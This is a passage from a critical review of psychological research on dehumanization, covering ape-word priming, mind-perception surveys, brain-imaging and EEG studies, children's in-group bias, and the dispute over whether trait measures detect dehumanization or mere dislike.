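When students believed the suspect was Black, ape words raised approval of the beating by almost a full point. This is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a medium effect. For the White suspect, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Students who had seen big-cat words did not judge the beating of the Black suspect more justified than that of the White suspect.

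This is among the more direct evidence that a dehumanizing association can affect moral judgment, because the researchers changed what participants saw instead of only correlating their opinions. But each condition had fewer than thirty people, and even the highest average was slightly below the middle of the scale. Every condition also used animal words, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from ape words raising approval and how much, if any, came from big-cat words lowering it.

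It is also unclear how far the experiment's result applies to animalistic dehumanization in general. Thinking of big cats did not make students more accepting of violence against the Black suspect, so the effect seems to depend on a particular comparison that has a racist history. Goff and colleagues similarly suggest that historical images of a group may work differently from the general tendency to favour one's own group. Comparisons with rats or insects have their own histories and may have different effects.

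In the last study, Goff and colleagues examined newspaper coverage of 153 defendants who faced the death penalty in Philadelphia between 1979 and 1999, and counted words that raters associated with apes, such as "jungle", "savage" and "wild". Coverage of Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 such words, compared with 2.2 for White defendants. Among Black defendants, the average was 12.7 for those sentenced to death and 6.2 for those who were not. This difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the number of articles, the severity of the crime and several other factors.

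The newspaper study cannot show that the language influenced any jury. Some of the words on the list, such as "predator" and "slaughter", are also ordinary words for a brutal killing, and a measure of severity may not capture everything that made a crime seem brutal to reporters and jurors. The study included only 15 White defendants, too few to establish whether the same relationship holds for them.

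### Blame, punishment and aid

If the two forms of dehumanization deny people different qualities, they might also weaken different kinds of moral concern. In *Blaming, praising, and protecting our humanity*, Bastian, Laham and colleagues (2011) distinguished three kinds of moral status. A being has moral value if its interests deserve protection, moral agency if it can do right or wrong, and moral responsibility if others can fairly hold it to account. In two studies, subtle differences in how human a person or group seemed affected whether participants blamed them, praised them, or considered them worthy of concern and rehabilitation. Each of these judgments was linked to particular human characteristics.

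We usually blame people because we think they could have reasoned and controlled themselves. The dual model therefore suggests that denying someone human uniqueness traits should make them seem less blameworthy, much as small children and animals do. Denying human nature traits, which include the capacity for deep feeling, should make a person's suffering seem less important. On this view, animalistic dehumanization can protect people from blame, but they also lose the respect we give to those who can answer for their actions.

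In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013), people in Australia and the United States read about crimes. In two experiments the crime was child molestation, a violent offence or a white-collar offence, and in a third its severity varied. Participants who dehumanized the offender more or felt more moral outrage recommended harsher punishment, and the type or severity of the crime did not fully explain either link. Dehumanization and outrage also statistically accounted for part of the link between how harmful a crime seemed and how severely participants wanted to punish it.

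Dehumanized offenders received harsher sentences, although we would expect lighter ones if dehumanization simply reduced blame. One reason may be that people punish for more than blame. They can want a dog put down after it bites a child without thinking it wicked, and they may want to lock up an offender who seems less than human because he seems dangerous and beyond reform. Participants may also have denied the offenders warmth and feeling more than reason, and so seen them as fully to blame but less worthy of mercy. Or the desire to punish may have come first and led participants to dehumanize the offenders. The experiments varied the crime and not the offender's apparent humanity, so they cannot show that dehumanization caused the harsher sentences.

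Vaes and colleagues cite a 2014 study of aid to disaster victims by Andrighetto and colleagues as evidence that dehumanization explains differences in helping that people's evaluations of the victims do not. The 2014 study goes further than the Hurricane Katrina study, which did not separate seeing a victim as human from liking her, but how much further depends on how well the researchers measured those evaluations.

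### When a mechanistic view may help

Haslam considers modern medicine one of the clearest settings for mechanistic dehumanization, partly because patients are expected to be passive while others act on their bodies. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz complained in 1973 that psychiatric diagnosis treats a person as a "defective machine". Haque and Waytz (2012) argued, however, that a mechanistic view can sometimes serve the patient.

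A surgeon replacing a heart valve has to think of the heart as a pump with a faulty part, and during the operation the patient's hopes and memories are mostly irrelevant. Doctors may also dehumanize patients to cope with the distress of caring for the dying, according to research Haslam mentions. A doctor who fully shared every patient's distress might become too upset to treat anyone well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general version of this idea, from Cameron, Harris and Payne (2016), in which people dehumanize others to limit the emotional strain of empathy, even while helping them.

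It is debatable whether the surgeon is dehumanizing the patient. Under the psychological definition, dehumanizing someone means believing that he has few feelings, which is different from setting his feelings aside for two hours. If asked afterwards how much the patient can suffer, the surgeon may well give the same answer as the patient's family.

Doctors who cope by thinking of their patients as less able to feel fit the definition. This may help them keep working, which also benefits their patients. But a doctor who underestimates a patient's pain may prescribe too little pain relief or dismiss a symptom that only the patient can report. A mechanistic view is therefore easier to defend in an operating theatre, where the patient is unconscious, than in a consultation, where the doctor needs to know what the patient feels.

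## What is denied when a person's mind is denied?

Mind denial means crediting someone with less capacity to feel, reason or plan than one would credit to someone else. For example, a doctor may underestimate a patient's pain because he thinks the patient feels less than other people do, even if he doesn't think the patient is rude, cold or unimaginative. The dual model's trait lists measure mind denial only indirectly, since words like "polite" and "curious" describe a personality. Psychologists who study mind perception ask about mental capacities directly, and their best-known study first asked about frogs, babies and God rather than enemies.

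### Agency and experience

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports an online survey about 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The other six were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling sounds.

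Respondents picked a question, such as which character is more capable of feeling pain, and answered it for all 78 possible pairs of characters. Eighteen questions were about mental capacities, and six were about personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers received 2,399 completed surveys from 2,040 people and analysed the capacities in three steps.

1. They averaged the comparisons, which gave every character a score on every capacity.
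2. They correlated the capacities across the 13 characters. Hunger and fear, for example, correlate strongly if the characters that seem most capable of hunger also seem most capable of fear.
3. They applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that could account for such a set of correlations.

Two dimensions, which Gray and her colleagues called "experience" and "agency", accounted for 97 percent of the variation. Experience is the capacity to feel, and it covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and it covers self-control, morality, memory, recognizing emotions, planning, communication and thought.

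Ordinary adults scored high on both experience and agency. The baby scored high on experience but low on agency, while God scored high on agency but low on experience. The robot scored very low on experience and in the middle on agency, and the dog scored below the adults on both. Theriault and Young (2014) use the robot and the baby to explain the distinction. We may think a robot can form complex goals but doubt that it feels pain or fear, whereas we readily believe a baby has sensations even though it can hardly form an intention or act on one.

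The two dimensions are less separate than this suggests. Some capacities clearly belong to one of them. In the supplement to Gray and colleagues' paper, hunger correlates at 0.97 with experience and 0.15 with agency, and self-control shows nearly the reverse. But thought correlates at 0.68 with experience and 0.73 with agency, and several other capacities are just as mixed. Gray and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation to experience and 8 percent to agency, but these are the shares before rotation, a routine step that makes dimensions easier to interpret. The published correlations imply that after rotation each dimension accounts for about 48 percent. Before rotation, the larger dimension is close to a general scale from little mind to much mind, so a single scale would describe most of the differences between the characters. The better argument for keeping two is that they seem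 to matter morally in different ways.

### Who deserves blame, and who deserves protection

In one of the personal judgments, respondents chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated with agency at *r* = 0.82 and with experience at 0.22. They also chose which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated with experience at 0.85 and with agency at 0.26. Gray and colleagues connect these results with a distinction they trace to Aristotle, between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them.

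If people apply the same rule to one another, denying someone's experience should weaken his claim to protection, and denying his agency should reduce the blame he receives, much as the dual model suggests for its two kinds of traits. In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray says that beliefs about capital punishment, abortion and torture depend on how people perceive experience and agency.

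The survey gives only indirect support for that. A pattern found across 13 characters as different as a frog and an accountant may not explain why someone would torture one man and spare another. Four of the six personal judgments, including liking a character and wanting to save it from destruction, also correlated with both dimensions. To connect mind perception with dehumanization, researchers have to show that people differ in how much mind they attribute to others, and that this affects how they treat them.

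### How this compares with the dual model

Agency resembles human uniqueness, and experience resembles human nature, but the two schemes don't match exactly.

Researchers use the word "agency" in different senses. Vaes and colleagues list it among the human nature traits that mechanistic dehumanization denies, presumably because a machine has no will of its own. In the mind survey, however, the robot scored higher on agency than on experience. A robot can pursue a goal that someone else has given it, so whether it has agency depends on whether the word means having a will of one's own or being able to pursue a goal.

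Emotions are also classified differently. Pride and embarrassment would count as secondary emotions in infrahumanization theory, but the mind survey groups them under experience, along with hunger and pain. Hunger and pain are more basic than most human nature traits. We can think a man is cold and shallow without doubting that a burn would hurt him. A low rating for warmth is therefore poor evidence that the rater denies the other person's capacity to suffer.

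### Body, heart and mind

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued that Gray's method cannot show which capacities people think belong together. A respondent who ranks 13 characters by their capacity for joy never has to consider how joy relates to pain. The rankings for joy and pain may be similar even if no respondent sees a connection between the two.

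Weisman and colleagues therefore reversed the task, asking each participant to rate a single character, or in one study a pair, on 40 mental capacities. In the first study, 405 Americans judged either a beetle or a robot, two cases about which people disagree. In the last study, 431 people each judged one of 21 entities, ranging from a stapler to an adult human.

All four studies produced three groups of capacities instead of two.

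| Group | Typical capacities |
|---|---|
| Body | Hunger, pain, tiredness, fear |
| Heart | Embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong, self-restraint |
| Mind | Remembering, seeing, communicating, working towards a goal |

Each group includes capacities from both sides of Gray's distinction. The heart, for instance, combines guilt, a feeling, with self-restraint, a form of agency. The longer list of capacities does not explain the new result, because when Weisman and colleagues gave 549 people the same 40 capacities but used Gray's method of comparing characters, they again found two dimensions close to agency and experience. They suggest that people use the two dimensions to compare beings, and the three groups to understand how any one being's mind works.

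That seems plausible, although their own analyses also combined ratings of different characters. Ratings of hunger and pain may have been correlated in the early studies partly because participants attributed both to beetles and neither to robots. Weisman and colleagues had originally planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately. When they did, the most reliable finding was that people distinguish emotions from perception, which supports only part of the three-way division.

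Weisman and colleagues' scheme of body, heart and mind still helps describe dehumanization. Likening someone to a machine would deny them body and heart but leave the mind intact, while likening them to an animal would leave mainly the body. Weisman and colleagues also suggest a possible third form, which exaggerates the heart at the expense of the other two. The scheme also shows a weakness in measures that average all kinds of experience together. A guard who believes that a prisoner feels pain but no shame would get the same middling score as one who half doubts both.

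### The brain's response to despised groups

Ratings depend on what people are willing to report. Harris and Fiske (2006), in *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, looked for signs of dehumanization in brain activity instead. They started from the stereotype content model, a theory that people judge groups by warmth and competence. A group seems warm if it appears to mean well, and competent if it appears able to carry out its intentions. Each combination of warmth and competence goes with a typical emotion toward the group.

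| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Pity: elderly and disabled people | Pride: middle-class Americans, Olympic athletes |
| **Low warmth** | Disgust: homeless people, drug addicts | Envy: rich people, business professionals |

Harris and Fiske predicted that people would dehumanize only the groups that seem both cold and incompetent. Ten Princeton students lay in a brain scanner and looked at 48 photographs of people from eight groups. After each photograph, they chose which of four emotions they felt. The researchers focused mainly on the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that usually responds more when people think about a person than about an object.

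Pictures from the pride, envy and pity groups raised prefrontal activity above the researchers' threshold, compared with a plain cross. Pictures of homeless people and drug addicts did not, but they produced more activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to fear, than the other pictures did. Twelve other students looked at objects, such as an overflowing toilet and a sports car. Only the enviable objects raised prefrontal activity, and only in a tiny area. The students explained that they envied the owner, not the object.

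The response to homeless people and addicts was weaker but not absent. In the area that the other three emotions had all activated, the test statistic for the disgust pictures peaked at 2.79, compared with 3.55 to 4.27 for the rest. With ten participants, 2.79 misses the 1 percent threshold that Harris and Fiske used but would pass the more common 5 percent one. Choosing an area because it responds to the other three emotions also biases the comparison against disgust. When Harris and Fiske compared each type of picture with the average of the other three, the disgust pictures produced no extra prefrontal activity, but neither did the pity pictures. They did not conclude that the students had dehumanized the elderly people in the pity pictures.

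Even a clearer difference would not settle what the students were thinking. Inferring a particular thought from activity in a brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is safe only if the region does nothing else, and Harris and Fiske acknowledge that the medial prefrontal cortex may have other functions. Mitchell (2006) reports that its lower part consistently responds when people describe their own inner states, such as their preferences. The students in the scanner were reporting their own feelings, so a weaker response might mean that pictures of addicts made them think less about themselves. It might also mean that they preferred not to dwell on what the person was going through, which would be a failure of attention rather than a belief that he has no mind.

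Later studies have only partly clarified the matter. In *Social groups that elicit disgust are differentially processed in mPFC*, Harris and Fiske found the weaker response again, in a study designed to counteract it by having participants judge what food a person would like instead of only estimating the person's age. Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026), in *The good, the bad, and the in-between*, used a different method with 30 Belgian students, looking for brain regions whose activity drops when the same group comes up twice in a row. Such a drop would suggest that the region stores a lasting idea of that group. They expected one in the medial prefrontal cortex for every group except the cold and incompetent one, but found no reliable drop there for any group. With only 15 people judging each group, the study could detect only large effects, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding.

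Brain scans are more useful when the conclusion doesn't depend on what a particular region does. Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues (2018) had participants rate ten groups, including Europeans, Muslims and rats, on four scales: dehumanization, dislike, dissimilarity, and how alike the group's members are. Participants' brain responses during the dehumanization ratings differed from those during the other ratings. This is some evidence that people who rate a group as less human are doing more than expressing dislike, though two questions can engage the brain differently for many reasons.

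### Seeing a face as a thing

Other researchers have looked for dehumanization in how people perceive faces. We normally recognize a face by the arrangement of its features as a whole, so turning it upside down makes it much harder to recognize. This effect is weaker for objects. Vaes and colleagues describe experiments in which participants recognized pictures of sexually objectified women or alleged criminals just as well upside down, as if processing them like objects. In another experiment, participants attributed fewer human traits to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

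These findings concern how people look at faces, which is weak evidence of what they believe about the minds behind them. A person may study an alleged criminal's face feature by feature, perhaps to remember it, while being sure that the criminal has a mind. The experiments with upside-down faces are better evidence that perception and judgment are connected, because disrupting perception changed how people rated the faces' traits.

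The task in which a doll's face gradually becomes human has a different problem, because opposite results could both be interpreted as bias in favour of the ingroup. Vaes and colleagues report that faces from a participant's own group tend to need a more human appearance before people accept them. But Zhou and Hare (2026), in *The Emergence of Belief Attribution and Dehumanization Are Associated*, describe an experiment by Hackel and colleagues in which people saw a mind more readily in faces from their own group. The first result could mean that people guard their own group's humanity more carefully, and the second that they grant it more freely. If researchers accept both interpretations, they will find bias whichever group is held to the stricter standard.

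### Detecting a mind before denying it

Vaes and colleagues try to explain findings like these by dividing the perception of minds into two phases. In the first, a person detects whether a mind is present. If none is, as with a coffee cup, the process stops. In the second, the person credits what he has detected with more or less mind, depending on what it looks like and on what he knows, wants and expects. Dehumanization happens in the second phase, because a person can only deny a mind he has already detected. On this account, the apparent paradox of seeing a victim as both human and less than human is an ordinary part of the process.

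The main evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Participants did an oddball task, in which they saw many pictures of one kind and occasionally one of another. The odd picture triggers a brain wave called the P300, which peaks 250 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appears and is larger the more the picture seems to stand out.

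In the first experiment, published in 2019, the frequent pictures showed scantily dressed men or women, and the rare ones showed doll-like figures modelled on them. The dolls produced a smaller P300 when they appeared among pictures of women than among pictures of men. Vaes and colleagues take this to mean that participants processed the objectified women more like dolls. When the men and women in the pictures were not objectified, participants distinguished them from the dolls equally clearly.

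Four later experiments used faces. Participants sorted each picture as human or avatar, and the rare pictures were blends of 30 percent human face and 70 percent doll. The researchers measured two waves, one for each proposed phase.

- **The N170** peaks at about 170 milliseconds and responds more to human faces than to objects or animal faces. It already distinguished humans from dolls, and it did so regardless of which group the faces came from or whether they were upside down.
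- **The P300** came later and varied with the group. In almost all the experiments, the dolls stood out less among outgroup faces than among ingroup faces. The size of this effect correlated with an indirect behavioural measure of how much mind participants attributed to the faces.

In the experiment where group membership did not affect the P300, turning the faces upside down did affect it. Vaes and colleagues think participants noticed the orientation of the faces more than the group label, which they saw only at the start of each block.

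This timing fits the two-phase account well, but it doesn't show that the phases concern minds. The N170 is a response to faces, and it might reflect participants telling skin from plastic before they consider whether the face belongs to someone with a mind. The P300 result might partly reflect familiarity. People have more trouble telling apart the faces of other ethnic groups, so a doll could stand out less among such faces because the observer knows them less well. The correlation with mind attribution counts against this explanation, and so does the fact that the N170 did not vary with the group. A stronger test would use groups that differ only in their label.

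### Children who grasp what others believe

If people must detect a mind before they can deny it, children who cannot yet reason about other minds should not dehumanize anyone. Zhou and Hare tested this prediction in two experiments in Kunshan, China, first with 117 children aged three to six and then with 130 aged three and four.

The children heard stories that tested whether they understood false beliefs. In one, Fangfang puts a ball in a basket and leaves, and Lili then moves the ball to a box. A child who expects Fangfang to look in the basket understands that other people can believe something untrue. Zhou and Hare counted a child as understanding beliefs if the child answered at least one such question correctly.

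Each child also chose a green or yellow team and learned that it was competing against the other one. After hearing that their own team had won, the children rated how human each team was, on a scale from 0 to 3 illustrated with silhouettes and faces that became more human. They used a similar scale to rate how much they liked each team. These were the average ratings:

| Children | Own team, humanness | Other team, humanness | Own team, liking | Other team, liking |
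|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, understood beliefs (94) | 2.54 | 1.29 | 2.64 | 1.35 |
| First experiment, did not (23) | 2.35 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 1.96 |
| Second experiment, understood beliefs (89) | 2.54 | 1.73 | 2.80 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment, did not (41) | 2.05 | 2.46 | 2.68 | 2.32 |

In both experiments, only the children who understood beliefs rated the other team as less human than their own. All the groups, including the children who did not understand beliefs, liked the other team less, so dislike seems to develop before the tendency to see others as less human. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for age and, in the first experiment, verbal ability.

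In the second experiment, children who understood beliefs also liked the other team significantly less than children who did not, although Vaes and colleagues describe the link with understanding beliefs as unique to dehumanization. Dislike appeared earlier than dehumanization, but it then seems to have grown along with the ability to think about minds. The experiments compared different children at a single point in time. Following the same children as they grow up would better show the order in which the two attitudes develop.

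Zhou and Hare also asked how spicy the other team's hamburgers should be, after explaining that spicy ones hurt the children's stomachs and made them cry. In the first experiment, dehumanization predicted spicier choices only among the 51 children who could also reason about what one person thinks another person believes. That link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for liking (*p* = 0.06). The second experiment found no link, though only 15 of its children could reason this way.

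The children's ratings also don't show what they denied to the other team. The question was how well its members "fit the definition of being human", and the pictures showed bodies and faces, not thoughts or feelings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Like Adults, Children Show Bias in Attributing Mental States to Others* describes a more direct test, in which five- and six-year-olds were less likely to mention what characters were thinking and feeling when the characters differed from them in gender or came from somewhere else. But the children may only have been less interested in those characters' minds, without believing that the characters thought and felt less.

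## Do the subtle measures detect dehumanization or only dislike?

Most of the traits and emotions that researchers use to measure humanness are also pleasant or admirable, and we are slower to call people warm, rational or civil when we dislike them. A respondent who rates another group low on these traits may therefore see its members as less human, or may only dislike them. This problem, known as the desirability confound, matters for any claim about moral concern, because dislike alone can explain why people are reluctant to help others.

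Suppose people generally think six traits are unique to humans, and respondents rate how typical each trait is of two groups on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Trait | Own group | Other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Rational | 68 | 56 | 12 |
| Warm | 72 | 57 | 15 |
| Jealous | 38 | 58 | −20 |
| Arrogant | 42 | 64 | −22 |
| Dishonest | 34 | 58 | −24 |

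If the researchers use only the words civil, rational and warm, the respondents' own group averages 70 and the other group 56, so the other group seems less human. If they add jealous, arrogant and dishonest, the averages become 54 and 58, and the other group seems more human. The respondents hold the same opinions in both cases and prefer their own group, so which group seems more human depends on the words the researchers choose.

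### What seems human depends on the comparison

In 2021 Harriet Over published seven challenges to the dehumanization hypothesis, several of which concern measurement. She argued that the traits in the dual model are mostly desirable, so low ratings may reflect familiar stereotypes and a preference for one's own group. She also pointed out that jealousy, arrogance and selfishness seem just as characteristic of humans, yet people are unlikely to reserve them for their own group. She argued too that the traits people consider human depend on what they are comparing humans with. They may think of rationality when the comparison is with animals, but are more likely to think of spite when it is with angels.

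Over and her colleagues at the University of York then tested these arguments. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, began by asking 30 people to judge 60 traits. Each scale ran from −50, for a trait that applies only to the other kind of being, to +50, for one that applies only to humans. These are some of the average ratings:

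| Trait | Humans or other species | Humans or robots | Humans or angels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt | 39.0 | 28.8 | 42.3 |
| Cultured | 38.3 | 34.2 | 16.4 |
| Rational | 23.3 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Jealous | 23.4 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Warm | 5.8 | 37.6 | −2.4 |
| Curious | 0.6 | 32.2 | 26.4 |

People thought corruption was as distinctively human as culture, which supports Over's complaint about the usual lists of human traits. Enock and colleagues asked three questions about what "human" means and got three different answers, so they suggest that Haslam may have found two senses of the word only because he asked two questions.

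This second criticism is less damaging. The ratings fit the dual model's division fairly well, since rationality separates humans from animals but not from robots, and warmth and curiosity do the opposite. People also insult each other with comparisons to animals and machines, whereas comparing someone to an angel isn't degrading.

### Corrupt opponents and uncultured immigrants

Enock and colleagues then ran seven experiments with 130 people each. Shortly before Britain's 2019 general election, supporters and opponents of Brexit rated how typical various traits were of each side. One experiment used ten desirable and ten undesirable traits that people had judged to distinguish humans from animals equally well. Participants rated desirable traits like "cultured" as more typical of their own side and undesirable traits like "corrupt" as more typical of the other. Averaged across all twenty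 traits, their ratings of the two sides did not differ significantly. The results were the same for traits that distinguish humans from robots.

A third experiment used the twenty traits that most distinguish humans from angels, nearly all of them unpleasant. Participants rated the other side 44.3 on average and their own side 18.4. If high ratings on human traits showed that people saw a group as human, these participants would have seen their opponents as much more human than themselves.

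In the other four experiments, right-wing Brexit voters rated immigrants, and people who had never been to prison rated criminals. The experiments also included traits that people think humans share with animals or robots, such as "energetic" or "efficient". These traits make dehumanization easier to detect, because the gap between the groups might be larger for human traits than for shared ones even if desirability also matters. Infrahumanization researchers use primary emotions for the same purpose.

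Desirability again had by far the largest effect, but humanness sometimes mattered too. When participants rated immigrants and their own group on traits related to the comparison with animals, the gap between the groups depended on how human the traits were (*p* = 0.002). The same was true when the researchers pooled this experiment with the equivalent one about criminals, for a total of 260 participants. Enock and colleagues take the dual model to predict a difference only for human traits. They discount these results because participants also rated their own group higher on the traits shared with animals.

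That test is stricter than the usual one in infrahumanization research, which only requires the gap to be larger for the human traits. The reported significance levels suggest that the gap was larger, but the effect was small. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect accounts for after setting the other effects aside, was 0.04 in the pooled data, compared with 0.33 for desirability. The experiments are good evidence that trait ratings mostly reflect how people evaluate a group, but they don't rule out a smaller effect of humanness.

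### Unpleasant to feel, or unpleasant to others

Leyens and his colleagues found that people credit their own group with more guilt and shame as well as more hope and love, which seemed to rule out the desirability confound in infrahumanization research. But dislike could also explain the result for guilt. Guilt is unpleasant mainly for the person who feels it, and we tend to think better of people who feel guilty after doing wrong, so someone who dislikes a group has a reason to deny that it feels guilt.

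In *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) therefore asked 60 people to rate 54 emotions on how uniquely human they are, how pleasant they are to feel, and how prosocial or antisocial they are. Participants rated guilt, remorse and melancholy as unpleasant to feel but not antisocial. The researchers then ran thirteen preregistered experiments with 130 people in each.

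The first six studies used emotions like those in earlier research. Christians rated Muslims, and other participants rated criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, climate change deniers and, in April 2020, people who ignored the UK's social distancing rules. The results partly reproduced the infrahumanization effect. Participants credited every outgroup except criminals and opponents of vaccination with less of both the pleasant and the unpleasant uniquely human emotions. But they also credited these four groups with less of some emotions that humans share with animals.

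The next six experiments covered the same groups but replaced the unpleasant emotions ("regret" and "remorse") with antisocial ones ("arrogance", "contempt", "scorn" and "schadenfreude", or pleasure in someone else's misfortune). Compared with their own group, participants now attributed less of the prosocial emotions to every outgroup and more of the uniquely human antisocial ones. They even attributed more uniquely human emotion overall to climate change deniers and people who ignored social distancing than to their own group.

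The participants probably condemned the conduct of most of these outgroups, which might explain why the groups seemed contemptuous to them. In the thirteenth experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by creating new groups. Participants estimated the number of dots in a series of pictures and were told they were either "object-estimators" or "spatial-estimators". They too gave their own group more of the prosocial emotions and the other group more of the uniquely human antisocial ones, so the pattern does not require a history of hostility.

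The results may not hold for every kind of group. Enock and colleagues note that people might attribute envy or bitterness to the homeless, but not contempt or schadenfreude, because those emotions suggest high status. The experiments also didn't retest the regional and national groups in the original studies. But they show that "uniquely human" emotions can't all be treated alike. Someone who thinks a criminal feels plenty of scorn but no remorse has a low opinion of the criminal's character, but hasn't denied him a human mind.

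The researchers used only direct ratings, although some of the earlier support came from association tests. They argue that those tests are ambiguous because a quick link between "immigrants" and "anger" might reflect the participant's own anger at immigrants. This objection is reasonable for anger but harder to apply to the finding that people link their own group with remorse.

### Helping and punishment

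The confound also matters for the reported links with moral concern. In *Reduced helping intentions are better explained by the attribution of antisocial emotions*, Enock and Over (2022) first tried to reproduce the link with helping reported after Hurricane Katrina. They had 200 right-wing British Christians rate the emotions of either Christians or Muslims and then say how likely they were to donate to a food bank run by a church or a mosque.

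The link reappeared. Each extra point of pleasant uniquely human emotion, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with 0.68 more points of willingness to help, and each point of unpleasant uniquely human emotion with 0.61 more. Each point of pleasant emotion that animals share was associated with only 0.28 more, and unpleasant shared emotions had no significant relation to helping.

A second study, with another 200 people, used prosocial and antisocial emotions instead.

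| Emotions attributed to the group | Change in willingness to help, per point |
|---|---|
| Uniquely human, prosocial (admiration, humility, optimism) | 0.54 |
| Uniquely human, antisocial (contempt, envy, resentment) | −0.55 |
| Shared with animals, prosocial (contentment, joy, tenderness) | 0.62 |
| Shared with animals, antisocial (anger, frustration, irritation) | −0.38 |

Whether an emotion was prosocial or antisocial predicted the direction of the link, but whether it was uniquely human did not. The researchers then showed 130 people emails in which a colleague or neighbour expressed one of the four kinds of emotion and asked for a small favour. Average willingness to help was 61.1 after prosocial emotions and 33.5 after antisocial ones. It was 45.7 after uniquely human emotions and 48.8 after shared ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a last study, with Christian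 or Muslim senders, it again mattered whether the emotions were prosocial but not whether they were uniquely human. The Katrina result may therefore mean only that people are more willing to help those who seem kind.

In *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) ran a similar test of the link that Bastian and colleagues had reported between dehumanizing criminals and punishing them harshly. Bastian and colleagues had controlled for moral outrage, but outrage at a crime differs from a low opinion of the criminal. Across six studies with 732 people, Brennan and colleagues first confirmed that participants recommended harsher punishment for violent criminals and thieves to whom they attributed fewer admirable human traits. They then asked half the participants in two new samples about undesirable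 human traits instead. For thieves, the recommended punishment was 0.43 points less harsh for each extra point on traits such as "cultured" and "moral", and 0.65 points harsher for each extra point on traits such as "corrupt" and "bitter". Overall, human traits no longer predicted punishment.

Next, the researchers changed how the criminals seemed. Each of 136 participants read about four prisoners applying for parole, each described with four traits, and rated their support for parole from 0 to 100.

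| Traits in the description | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to humans | 78.0 (cultured, civilized, sophisticated, moral) | 27.9 (corrupt, controlling, arrogant, bitter) |
| Shared with animals | 77.6 (energetic, trusting, genuine, curious) | 49.8 (uncultured, unrefined, unsophisticated, stupid) |

On average, the prisoners with uniquely human traits received less support, though they should have received more if being seen in human terms protected people. In a parallel study about traits shared with robots, desirability made a large difference, but humanness made no statistically significant difference.

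The parole results are less decisive than they look, however. A corrupt, controlling prisoner sounds more likely to reoffend than a stupid one, regardless of which traits people consider more human. Calling someone uncultured and unrefined also denies him human uniqueness traits, so the participants who read those words were arguably reading an animalistic description. They supported parole for this prisoner less than for the cultured one but more than for the corrupt one. That fits the dual model's suggestion that animalistic dehumanization makes people seem less blameworthy, but it doesn't support the idea that people want to punish those they see as animal-like more than someone they see as human but wicked.

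### A different analysis of the same traits

In *Dehumanization after all*, Vaes defends the older research. He argues that most earlier studies did balance pleasant and unpleasant words or control for pleasantness statistically, so the York group had exaggerated the problem. He also objects to relying on a handful of traits that other people have rated for humanness, because people disagree about which traits are human and a list of five or ten may not represent the idea well.

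He therefore reused all 60 York traits in two studies, also registered in advance. For each study, he recruited 130 UK residents and kept the data from 127. The method had three steps.

1. Each participant rated every trait four times: how typical it is of the average UK national, how typical it is of the average immigrant, how positive it is, and how human it is. "Human" meant compared with other species in one study and compared with robots in the other.
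2. For each participant, Vaes calculated how closely typicality and humanness were correlated across the 60 traits, once for UK nationals and once for immigrants. He removed the part of the correlation that the participant's own ratings of positivity could explain.
3. He compared the two correlations. If the traits that people find typical of UK nationals are also the ones they find most human, and this is less true of immigrants, then immigrants seem less human whether or not the traits are flattering.

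| Humans compared with | Average correlation, UK nationals | Average correlation, immigrants | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.68 |
| Robots | 0.04 | −0.003 | 0.28 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also thought more positive traits were typical of immigrants than of UK nationals. Vaes had not expected this and attributes it to a mostly left-wing sample. This preference strengthens his case, because dislike cannot explain why people who preferred immigrants still associated them with less human traits.

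The *d* of 0.68 looks substantial partly because participants varied little. A correlation of 0.08 means that humanness accounts for less than one percent of the variation in how typical the traits seemed. Vaes rightly points out that correlations within one person's ratings tend to be small because single ratings are unreliable, but even a reliable measure might show only a slight tendency.

### Why the two analyses disagree

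The York group mostly compared how strongly respondents attributed human traits to different groups, while Vaes compared how each group's ratings changed as the traits became more human. The two methods can give different results. Suppose a respondent gives UK nationals and immigrants the same average rating, 50, for human traits, but gives UK nationals 40 and immigrants 60 for traits that animals share. The York experiments about Brexit included no shared traits, so they would show no dehumanization here. In Vaes's analysis, the correlation between how human a trait is and its rating would be positive for UK nationals and negative for immigrants.

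The York experiments with shared traits could detect such a pattern, and their results are closer to Vaes's than the two papers' titles suggest. For immigrants, Enock and colleagues found that the gap between the groups depended on humanness when the comparison was with animals, but not when it was with robots. Vaes also found a larger effect in the comparison with animals. The two sides disagree partly about whether such a weak effect counts as dehumanization when desirability has a much stronger one.

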